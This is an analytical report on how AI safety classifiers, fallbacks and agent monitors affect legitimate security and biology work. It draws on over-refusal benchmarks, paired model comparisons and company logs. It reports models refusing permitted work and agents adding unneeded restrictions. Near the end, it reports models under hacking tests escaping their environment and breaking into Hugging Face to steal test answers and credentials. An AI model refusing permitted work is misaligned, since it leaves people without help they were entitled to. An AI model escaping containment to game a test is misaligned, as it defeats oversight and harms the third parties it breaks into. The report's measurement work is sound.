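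Other methods come closer to human judgement than phrase matching does. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labellers on 90.0% of replies, while a classifier trained to recognise refusals agreed on 96.3%. The classifier's agreement fell to 89.5% when the comparison included replies on which the labellers had disagreed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a language model acting as judge matched the human labels on 95 of 100 replies.

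A judge can still fail badly on particular models. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people reviewed 500 replies that a small AI judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. The errors mattered most for two models that tend to give long, hedged answers, and such errors can change which model looks most restrictive.

Detection errors distort the measured refusal rate most when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 1,000 requests, and the detector finds all 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 as refusals. The detector then reports about 30 refusals, three times the true number.

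### Results on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the competition prompts on current models. In the closest substitute, *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions from a public security forum to eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. Three security experts had sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The benign ones caused almost no trouble. In one set of 25, which the researchers sent to all eight models, 199 of the 200 replies gave full help. This may be due as much to easier questions as to better models, since every question had to make sense without an attached file or log.

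The 50 ambiguous questions asked for dual-use help or left it unclear whether the user had permission. They produced 400 replies:

| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Full help | 301 |
| Limited help that leaves out the operational part | 76 |
| Refusal by the model | 9 |
| Block by the provider, with no reply from the model | 14 |

The refusal rate for these replies is 2% if only the model's own refusals count, 6% if the provider's blocks also count, and 25% if limited help counts as well.

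The experts' labels also restrict what the test can find. Someone testing their own website, for example, asked how to spread login attempts across many addresses to get around a limit. The experts classed the question as high-risk and decided a model should refuse it. A penetration tester with written permission might need the same answer. The benign set leaves out such requests, so its near-perfect score accounts for false positives but not for legitimate work that safeguards are designed to block.

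In biology, refusal rates differ far more between models. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set applies one protein-design task to a harmless human protein, to a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and to a toxin or a protein from an organism under special US controls. They sent every prompt to each model five times and had three AI judges label the replies. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which the researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, maintains, models refuse between 0% and 91% of the harmless versions. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless versions and a slightly smaller share of the pathogen versions.

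Results like these go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless prompts, Opus 4.7 refused 77% and Opus 4.8 refused 57%, although two of the three judges had changed by the last test. With changes this large between consecutive versions, the 2024 results from the student competition are a poor guide to the models defenders use now.

A test of safeguards needs to include some requests that the model should refuse, because otherwise a model with no safeguards would get the best score. Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the harmless prompts, but only about 9% of a separate set of clearly dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless prompts and practically all of the dangerous ones.

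The leaderboard also counts refusing the most sensitive protein-design prompts as a success. One of them asks for a protein that binds to a staphylococcal toxin, which is how a researcher might begin work on an antidote, so a model can raise its score by refusing a legitimate researcher.

### Why the rates differ so much

Two tests of added safeguards gave very different results. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models written security rules and sent them 731 ordinary programming tasks. When the rules named specific attack commands, the models refused 0.11% to 0.14% of the tasks on average, or about one task each. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards one at a time on a small model from 2023, using 100 harmless prompts, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one. The model refused 8% of the prompts with no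 safeguard added, and 8% to 39% with one, depending on the safeguard.

Much of the difference comes from how closely the requests resemble harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one safeguard, a probe of the model's activations, to block 1% of ordinary instructions. On the 100 lookalike prompts, adding this probe raised refusals from 8% to 26%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, found the same pattern when they tested eleven other safeguards on six small models. The models refused a larger share of XSTest's prompts than of 1,000 ordinary questions. So a malware analyst can learn very little from a rate of 0.1% on everyday coding, because most of her requests resemble harmful ones.

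Broad rules can also make a model refuse more legitimate requests. Wu and colleagues also wrote rules based on cases in which a model had gone along with an attack. These rules describe general warning signs, such as a claim to be an administrator, that can appear in ordinary tasks. With one set of these rules, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of the programming tasks, or about 119, compared with two when the rules named specific commands for the same group of attacks.

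Safeguards can also interact. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven together, the model refused 83% of the harmless prompts. It had answered 23 of the refused prompts under each safeguard alone, so the separate tests would have predicted a refusal rate of only 60%. It also answered only two of 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Commercial systems use much newer models, so these rates don't carry over to them, but a company that combines several safeguards should still test them together.

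Even the standing instructions placed before a user's question can change how often a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues tested different versions of these instructions on five models. Refusal rates moved by at most 7 percentage points for Anthropic's two models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A company that builds a product on one of those three could get a very different refusal rate from the published one just by writing its own instructions.

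### What tests of single requests leave out

Most of these tests end with the model's first reply. They don't record how long a professional then spends rewording the question, whether a later attempt works or whether anyone finishes the task.

Retrying after a refusal may also be harder than the first-reply figures suggest. Yang and colleagues wrote conversations in which a model had apparently refused a question twice, then asked the question again in the same words. On the ambiguous questions, the share of replies giving full help fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. When the two scripted replies were acceptances instead, the share rose to 81.0%. A defender who is refused may therefore do better to start a new conversation, although real refusals vary more than scripted ones. On benign questions, the scripted refusals made almost no difference, and 397 of 400 replies still gave full help.

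Longer conversations can reduce help even without an earlier refusal. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues scripted a dialogue that went through a task in steps and ended with a request for a second version of the result. On benign questions, fully helpful replies fell from 199 to 180 out of 200. Claude Opus 4.6 gave full help on 72 of 75 questions when asked directly, but on only 37 after the dialogue. Some of that extra caution may have been justified, because the 75 questions included high-risk ones.

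One refusal can end an AI agent's task. Weidener and colleagues describe protein-design pipelines that stop if the model refuses at any step. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of a refusal, about 18% of runs will fail. *AgentBoundary* (2026) notes that XSTest and OR-Bench score single replies and do not test authorised use of tools. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether models completed the programming tasks, so they would miss a case where an agent accepted all 731 but finished fewer of them because of the security rules.

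In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) judged entire agent runs. They counted an over-refusal when an agent declined permitted work or imposed unnecessary restrictions that seriously impaired the work. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had given full help on 47 of Yang and colleagues' 50 ambiguous questions, so a good score on single questions does not guarantee a good score on longer work. But *BLINDSPOT* also used different tasks, including finance and office work, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the length of the runs.

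Judging whole runs shows which tasks fail, but not how much the safeguard slows the ones that succeed. To measure that delay, a tester has to time comparable tasks with and without the safeguard.

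## Comparing the same model with and without safeguards

A count of refusals doesn't show how much work they stopped. Some blocked tasks would have failed anyway because they were too hard for the model, and the fallback model completes others. A paired comparison accounts for both. The tester runs the same model on the same tasks under two levels of safeguards, so any difference in the results beyond chance comes from the safeguards.

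- Points lost = success rate with looser safeguards − success rate with stricter ones.
- Share of solvable tasks lost = points lost ÷ success rate with looser safeguards.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic can make this comparison because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic ran version 5.1 of both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Many of the tasks involve science or engineering, such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Both models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at maximum thinking effort. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of 660 trials and Fable 5.1 in 55.8% of 990.

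The gap is 5.1 points, so the safeguards stop Fable from solving 8.4% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. This estimate is rough because Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, which puts the 95% interval for the gap at about 0.3 to 9.9 points. The true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to a sixth of the solvable tasks.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that a footnote in Anthropic's launch table attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks involve no cybersecurity. If so, most of the loss comes from false positives. The blogger also calls this the first time Anthropic put the model with and without safeguards in one benchmark table, but Anthropic had done so in June.

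| Version | Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Share of solvable tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% | 42% | about 7% |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 8.4% |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.9% |

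A refusal count can greatly overstate how much work safeguards prevent, as the June result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 shows. Safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each interrupted task. Fable's score was only 3.7 points below Mythos's, so fewer than one interruption in five turned a success into a failure. The loss was small because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good on this benchmark, scoring 82.7% on its own. It would be larger on tasks where the stronger model has a bigger lead.

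Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the version 5.2 figures, which come from a different benchmark, with 70 tasks from scientific research. The gap of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from zero, since the standard errors for earlier models on this benchmark were 3.5 to 4.5 points. The gap also doesn't show that the newer safeguards reduce performance less than those of version 5.1, because the tasks have changed.

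These pairs also leave out the work that the safeguards block most. In June, Anthropic published no Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the central task. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the ProgramBench tests. The version 5.2 page also lists scores for Mythos but not Fable in cybersecurity and protein design. The published pairs therefore provide little evidence about intended blocks of legitimate work.

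Even a complete set of pairs would miss some of the ways safeguards disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic trained some refusals into the weights that Fable and Mythos share, so comparing the two doesn't show the effect of those refusals. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't measure how much work an interruption wastes. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis and found that most refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had begun the analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. A biologist with no fallback set up can lose that progress.

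### How outside testers scored Fable 5

Outside testers couldn't compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5 in June, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. They had to test Fable 5 alone and decide how to score the tasks it blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes what they did. Testers who used the API could choose whether to turn on a fallback. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, but only a separate log recorded the switch, so a tester who didn't check the log would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

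Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, used the fallback model, Opus, and counted its answers towards Fable's score. Opus answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The combined score measures what a customer with the fallback receives, but it doesn't isolate the safeguards' effect, because Fable can lose points to them and still rank first.

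Vals AI, another testing company, published two scores for each benchmark. One included the fallback's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure, which is what a customer without a fallback experiences. The overall Vals Index was nearly the same either way, at 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

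The difference between Vals AI's two scores shows how much the fallback helps. On GPQA Diamond, Opus correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable had refused them. Calculating how much the safeguards lower the score requires a result for the unrestricted model, Mythos 5, which scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. If the two companies' set-ups are comparable, the safeguards lower the score by about 1 point with a fallback and 38.5 points without one.

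Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows what happens when that third score is missing. On SRE Bench, whose name refers to site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% without it. These percentages imply the following results:

- Tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone: 28 of 67 passed, or 42%.
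- Tasks with help from a fallback: 32 of 195 passed, or 16%.

The fallback models may have done worse than Fable would have, or the safeguards may have interrupted the harder tasks. Testing Mythos 5.1 on the same 195 tasks would show which explanation is right. The same problem affects Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap between their pass rates doesn't measure how much the diversion reduced performance.

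Fallback rates also depend on the tasks tested and on whether the rate is measured by task or by token. In June, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of realistic professional work, compared with 8% on the Intelligence Index. In September, it reported that the fallback model produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens (the word fragments that models write) on the index. The 4% and 8% figures aren't directly comparable, because a short answer to a science question counts as a whole task but contributes few tokens.

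A fallback count can also miss refusals by the model itself. In the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, only a block by a safety classifier triggers the fallback. If the model declines in its own words, the software doesn't pass the question to Opus.

### The multiple-choice probe

The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Both models received the first fifteen questions in each of eight subjects through the same software.

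| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a fault in the software or the wording of the prompts probably didn't cause the blocks. But Opus is a different model with different safeguards, so the probe measures how much more often Fable blocks these questions than Opus does. It doesn't measure how many correct answers the blocks prevented, which would require Mythos 5's answers.

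The samples are also small. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* concludes that the classifier is harsher on school biology than on virology, but a gap of 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. For college medicine, 8 blocks out of 15 are consistent with a true block rate from 27% to 79%.

The study warns that Anthropic can change the classifier on its servers at any time without changing the model, so the rates describe one configuration at one time. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives. A paired test has the same weakness, so a tester should run both versions over the same days and publish the dates.

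### Costs that leave no block to count

Some safeguards discourage people from using the model. Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, for safety monitoring. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because this requirement would have exposed its secret questions. A professional with confidential files might make the same choice, and the classifier's logs would not show it.

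A company can also weaken a model by leaving material out of its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. A security analyst who asks this model about an attack may get a worse answer without being told that a safeguard is responsible. Researchers can't measure this loss by counting refusals, and an access programme can't restore the missing knowledge by relaxing a filter.

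Moonshot wanted the model to be worse at hacking, so the 9.5-point fall on a hacking test is partly a sign that the safeguard works, and it doesn't measure harm to defenders. Some of that fall may be a real loss for a penetration tester. An analyst who reads logs may lose nothing, or may lose more than the score reflects if understanding an intrusion depends on the material that was filtered out. To measure the harm to defenders, Moonshot would have to give the filtered and unfiltered models the same defensive tasks, such as removing an intruder or repairing a flaw, and compare the results.

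### Random assignment of professionals

All these comparisons test models without a professional, who might rephrase a blocked question, open another tool or give up. A stronger design would randomly assign vetted professionals to two levels of safeguards on the same model and record how long their tasks take and whether they finish them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in results beyond chance would come from the safeguards. A hold-out can show which blocks were mistaken but not how they affected the work.

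The access programmes offer a fair way to make this comparison. If a company can't admit every approved applicant at once, it can admit them in random order and compare those already admitted with those still waiting. Nobody loses access they would otherwise have had, and everyone with looser safeguards has passed the vetting. Anthropic already runs A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Its report on version 5.1 analyses about 20,000 conversations from such tests on each of two products, though for the model's apparent mood.

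The company would have to randomise either people or tasks. If it randomises tasks, each professional works under both conditions, which removes differences in skill between the groups. But someone whose request is blocked in the morning may word the afternoon's questions more cautiously, or stop bringing security work to the model. The block would then affect tasks in the unrestricted condition too, and the trial would underestimate how much the safeguards hinder work. Randomising people largely avoids this but requires more participants.

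Researchers should analyze participants who switch to a competitor's model as part of their assigned group, because the time a workaround takes is part of the burden safeguards impose. Participants will notice when a block or a fallback interrupts them, so the trial can't completely hide which group they are in. Graders shouldn't know which group produced the finished work.

The trial would also need many tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

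- Tasks per group = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)², where *a* and *b* are the completion rates in the two groups.

If stricter safeguards lowered completion from 80% to 75%, a trial would need about 1,090 tasks in each group to detect the drop, compared with about 135 if completion fell to 65%. A trial limited to the kinds of work that safeguards interrupt most, such as malware analysis, could be much smaller than one covering all professional work. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent. If each professional contributes twenty tasks, the trial needs more in total, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

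## Figures from AI companies' own logs

AI companies' own systems record how often safeguards interrupt people, so the companies can measure this without running a trial. When a classifier blocks the analyst's question about her server logs, the company can see which safeguard fired, how high the request scored and which model answered instead. It can also see whether she reworded the question, ended her session there, came back the next day or cancelled a month later. Outsiders can see only what happens to their own requests. A business that uses the API can count its blocks, but it can't tell whether its rate is typical. In a June notice quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic said that flagged requests would come back with a reason.

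Logs don't show whether a blocked request was legitimate, so someone has to read a sample. Anthropic keeps Fable users' prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It then deletes the text in almost all cases, so it would have to judge a new sample each month and keep the verdicts to track false positives over a year. It may have no text to read for some business customers, because under a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards it plans to run automated monitoring on prompts stored in the customer's own systems. It could presumably still count blocks, but it might need the customer's help to find out which were mistakes.

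A company can also use its logs to estimate whether blocks drive people away. A classifier scores each request, so the company can compare users whose requests scored just above the blocking threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. These requests are nearly the same, while a comparison of blocked users with everyone else would mislead because security analysts, for example, may come and go differently from people who want recipes. Suppose 80% of users just below the threshold return within a week, and 74% of users just above it. The block probably caused most of that gap. Only the company can make this comparison, because outsiders don't have the scores. The estimate holds for borderline requests, and a tester whose request scored far above the threshold may react quite differently.

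### Fable 5 from launch to relaunch

Anthropic has published a figure or a remark about interventions with almost every change to Fable's safeguards in 2026, but it has measured the interventions in different ways.

| Date | Change | Published effect | What it is measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with most biology and chemistry blocked | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | All sessions, all subjects |
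| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws the model under US export controls | None | |
| 1 July | The model returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | Harmless coding requests flagged "more often" | The launch classifier |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 before the update, in Anthropic's testing |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | Fable 5's previous safeguards, per Claude Code session |
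| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocked requests | Fable 5.1, in early testing |

The under-5% figure is the only one in the table that gives a level rather than a change, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic published it on launch day and attributed it to "early data", so the sessions must have taken place before the public could use the model. The early results on the launch page come largely from software and finance companies, whose staff seldom ask about biology. If those companies were typical of the early testers, the wider public would have encountered more fallbacks. The figure also includes blocks on suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. Few professionals would count those blocks as harm to their work.

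Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that a reporter asked Anthropic to quantify Fable's refusals the day after the launch and got no immediate answer. That evening, a spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict. Claburn also cites a bug report in which Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, said that the classifier fired on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". His experience is compatible with Anthropic's average. If 4% of users had a fallback in every session, the rest never had one, and everyone ran the same number of sessions, the average would still be under 5%.

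Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. The government had learned of the way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some defenders regained access earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

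For anyone who had already moved work to Fable 5, losing access for those weeks was probably more disruptive than any classifier. An intervention rate doesn't include that disruption, because there were no sessions to count. A company could report the days a model was unavailable alongside the rate.

The relaunched model had a new classifier, trained to stop the technique that Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but gives no rate for the extra blocks on routine coding and debugging. Coding is so common that this rate greatly affects the total. With a hypothetical 10 million coding requests a day, a rate of one in ten thousand would add 1,000 blocks a day, and a rate of one in fifty would add 200,000.

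### Sessions, requests and organisations

Anthropic reported much lower rates than 5% in its earlier research on classifiers. In a January 2025 paper, its first "constitutional classifiers", trained from a written list of what to allow and what to block, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor described in January 2026 refused 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier the researchers compared it with. These figures are out of date because the classifiers guarded older models and looked for a narrow range of weapons questions, whereas Fable's launch safeguards covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry.

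Part of the gap between 0.05% and 5% may also come from the unit. A rate of 0.05% of requests and a rate of 5% of sessions can describe the same system:

- 1,000 sessions of 100 requests each make 100,000 requests.
- If 50 sessions meet one block each, safeguards intervene in 5% of sessions.
- The same 50 blocks are 0.05% of requests.

A coding agent could plausibly send 100 requests in a session, since it may send the model a new one after every command it runs. In chats of five requests, one block in 5% of sessions would mean that 1% of requests were blocked. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how long the sessions are and whether the blocks cluster. A company that publishes either rate should therefore also publish the average number of requests per session.

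A safeguard that affects a small share of all traffic can affect a much larger share of some organisations' traffic. Claburn reports from the model's system card that Anthropic estimated its initially hidden safeguard on AI-development requests would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their traffic. These organisations probably send more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

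Closing a user's account lowers the intervention rate. A penetration tester whose requests are blocked ten times a month adds ten to the monthly total. Once the company bans her, she adds none, even though she can no longer use the model at all. Any report of the rate should therefore include the number of bans and how many were reversed on appeal.

### An 85% cut that left professional biology blocked

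For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that in its own testing, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It expected the improvement to show in teaching, clinical work, and everyday health questions such as what a lab result means.

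A relative cut tells a user little unless she knows the starting rate. Consider someone with 20 sessions a month and a cut of 85%:

- From 50% of sessions to 7.5%: ten interrupted sessions a month become one or two.
- From 0.5% of sessions to 0.075%: one interrupted session every ten months becomes one every five or six years.

The first user would notice the change within days. The second might never notice it.

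Anthropic has hinted at the starting rate for biology, at least, by saying that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If "almost all" means 95%, and people keep asking the same questions, about 14% of biology requests still fall back. But the questions have probably changed, because some people who had given up on Fable for biology will have returned once it began to answer, bringing requests that the test may not have included. The number of fallbacks could therefore fall by less than 85%, even if the test was accurate.

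The 85% cut in fallbacks was uneven across fields. Anthropic still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5, and states that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Researchers in these fields could therefore see as many fallbacks as before.

| Source of the request | Fallbacks before | Fallbacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education | 850 | 0 |
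| Professional research | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 |

Anthropic acknowledges that some everyday questions still fall back. But if most of the improvement went to patients and students, a drug developer could have read the announcement and found no change in her own work. The blocks she encounters are also intended, so a count of false positives would omit them both before and after the improvement. Separate figures for everyday questions and professional research would have made this clear.

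The same percentage appeared again in September, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions with the release of Fable 5.1. This is most likely the August improvement, measured again from the same starting point. A second 85% cut on top of the first would leave only about 2% of the original fallbacks, instead of 15%. Giving the starting date with the percentage would settle which it is.

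### Fewer cybersecurity interventions, for two reasons

The other September figure, on cybersecurity, is Anthropic's estimate that users of Claude Code would see "around 60% fewer interventions per session". Kelly (2026) quotes it in *Claude Fable 5.1: 60% Fewer Safeguard Interventions*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. The two descriptions are not equivalent. Anthropic, quoted by ITPro, attributes the fall partly to now allowing Fable 5.1 to help discover software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

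Under Fable 5's policy, blocks on vulnerability discovery were mostly intended. When Anthropic drops such a rule, the interventions disappear without the classifier becoming any more accurate. Suppose 100 interventions on Fable 5 had divided like this:

| Reason for the intervention | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering vulnerabilities | 40 | 0 |
| Harmless work blocked by mistake | 40 | 20 |
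| Penetration testing | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60% here, but mistakes fall by only half. The penetration tester gains nothing, while the analyst who looks for flaws in her own company's code gains a great deal, whether Anthropic changed the rule or improved the classifier. That distinction matters for measuring how well the classifier separates harmless requests from dangerous ones, which can't be determined from the 60% figure without a breakdown.

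The starting point is also uncertain here. The estimate compares Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, presumably the stricter ones in place since July. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic instead compares the model with Fable 5 at launch and reports fewer false positives. If the July classifier had raised interventions from 2% of sessions to 3%, for example, a 60% cut would bring them to 1.2%. That is only 40% below the launch rate, because part of the cut would undo the July increase.

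The system card also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity. A wider margin would normally block more harmless work, so the new permission and a more accurate classifier must have more than made up for it. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a weaker model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards had already triggered fewer fallbacks than Fable 5's, and that Anthropic had deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. An analyst tired of interruptions might therefore switch to Opus 5 for all her work. Her switch would lower Fable's intervention rate, even though she would now be using the weaker model for questions that Fable would have answered.

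Access programmes have a similar effect on the totals. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic directs organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to its expanded verification programmes. When a security team moves to Mythos, its blocked requests no longer count towards Fable's total. In the invented month described earlier, security work accounted for 20,000 of 39,800 interventions. If a quarter of that work moved to Mythos, Fable's total would fall by about 13% with no change to its classifiers. The teams that moved would be better off, but a solo researcher who couldn't join a programme would be blocked as often as before.

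The September and November reductions, 60% and 55%, can't be multiplied to conclude that 18% of the original interventions remain, because they measure different things. The September estimate covers cybersecurity interventions per session in one product, while the November one, which Pogorelec reported, covers blocked requests in early testing. The launch figure averages over every product and subject, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards intervene in cybersecurity work. Anthropic tells customers that Fable 5.2's safeguards send "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, but a security team deciding whether to build its work on Fable needs to know whether "many" means a tenth of its requests or most of them.

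Outside tests can show which kinds of work are most exposed to fallbacks, but not how much of that work real customers do. In a chart that accompanies *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, June fallback rates varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A company's logs could provide both kinds of information if the company sorted sessions by task and published the fallback rate for each.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

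On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI warned customers to expect more interruptions from its own new model, Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the warning, which Kelly quotes, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards "may occasionally flag legitimate activity as potential cyber misuse or unauthorized behavior", and may then slow, pause or stop the work. OpenAI said this could affect long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

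The words "unauthorized behavior" point to a kind of intervention that Fable's figures don't cover. Fable's classifiers look for dangerous requests. OpenAI also monitors for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as an agent going beyond its assigned task. A false alarm from this monitor can end a programmer's session even though she asked for nothing sensitive. Rewording the request may not help her, and an access programme that vets users might not either, because the alarm was about the agent's actions.

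The share of requests or sessions with an intervention is a poor measure for such a monitor, because the risk of a wrongful stop grows with the length of the task. Suppose the monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping an agent in each hour, independent of earlier hours.

| Length of the task | Chance of a mistaken stop |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% |
| 8 hours | 8% |
| 24 hours | 21% |

A company whose customers mostly run short tasks would report a low rate of mistaken stops per task, while customers who leave agents working overnight would lose a substantial share of their runs. Mistaken stops per hour of agent work would allow a fairer comparison.

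How long a task had been running when it was stopped also matters. Kelly notes that when Astra's monitor pauses a task on the API, the task simply stops. If that happens in the twentieth hour, the customer may have to work out what the agent had already changed before starting again. OpenAI's logs should show when the task began, when the monitor intervened, and whether the customer resumed, restarted or abandoned the work. The company could use those records to publish the hours of agent work lost to mistaken stops, which would be far more informative for customers than the word "occasionally".

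## Incident reports from responders who were refused help

An AI company can see in its logs that a safeguard fired, but not whether the customer had an intruder in the network at the time. Only the people who responded to the intrusion can provide that information, and some of them publish a report afterwards. The best-documented case of a safeguard blocking incident response comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

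### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They spent about two and a half days inside and took several credentials and five datasets of test solutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how its responders then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI agents to read the whole log, rebuild the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company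 Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

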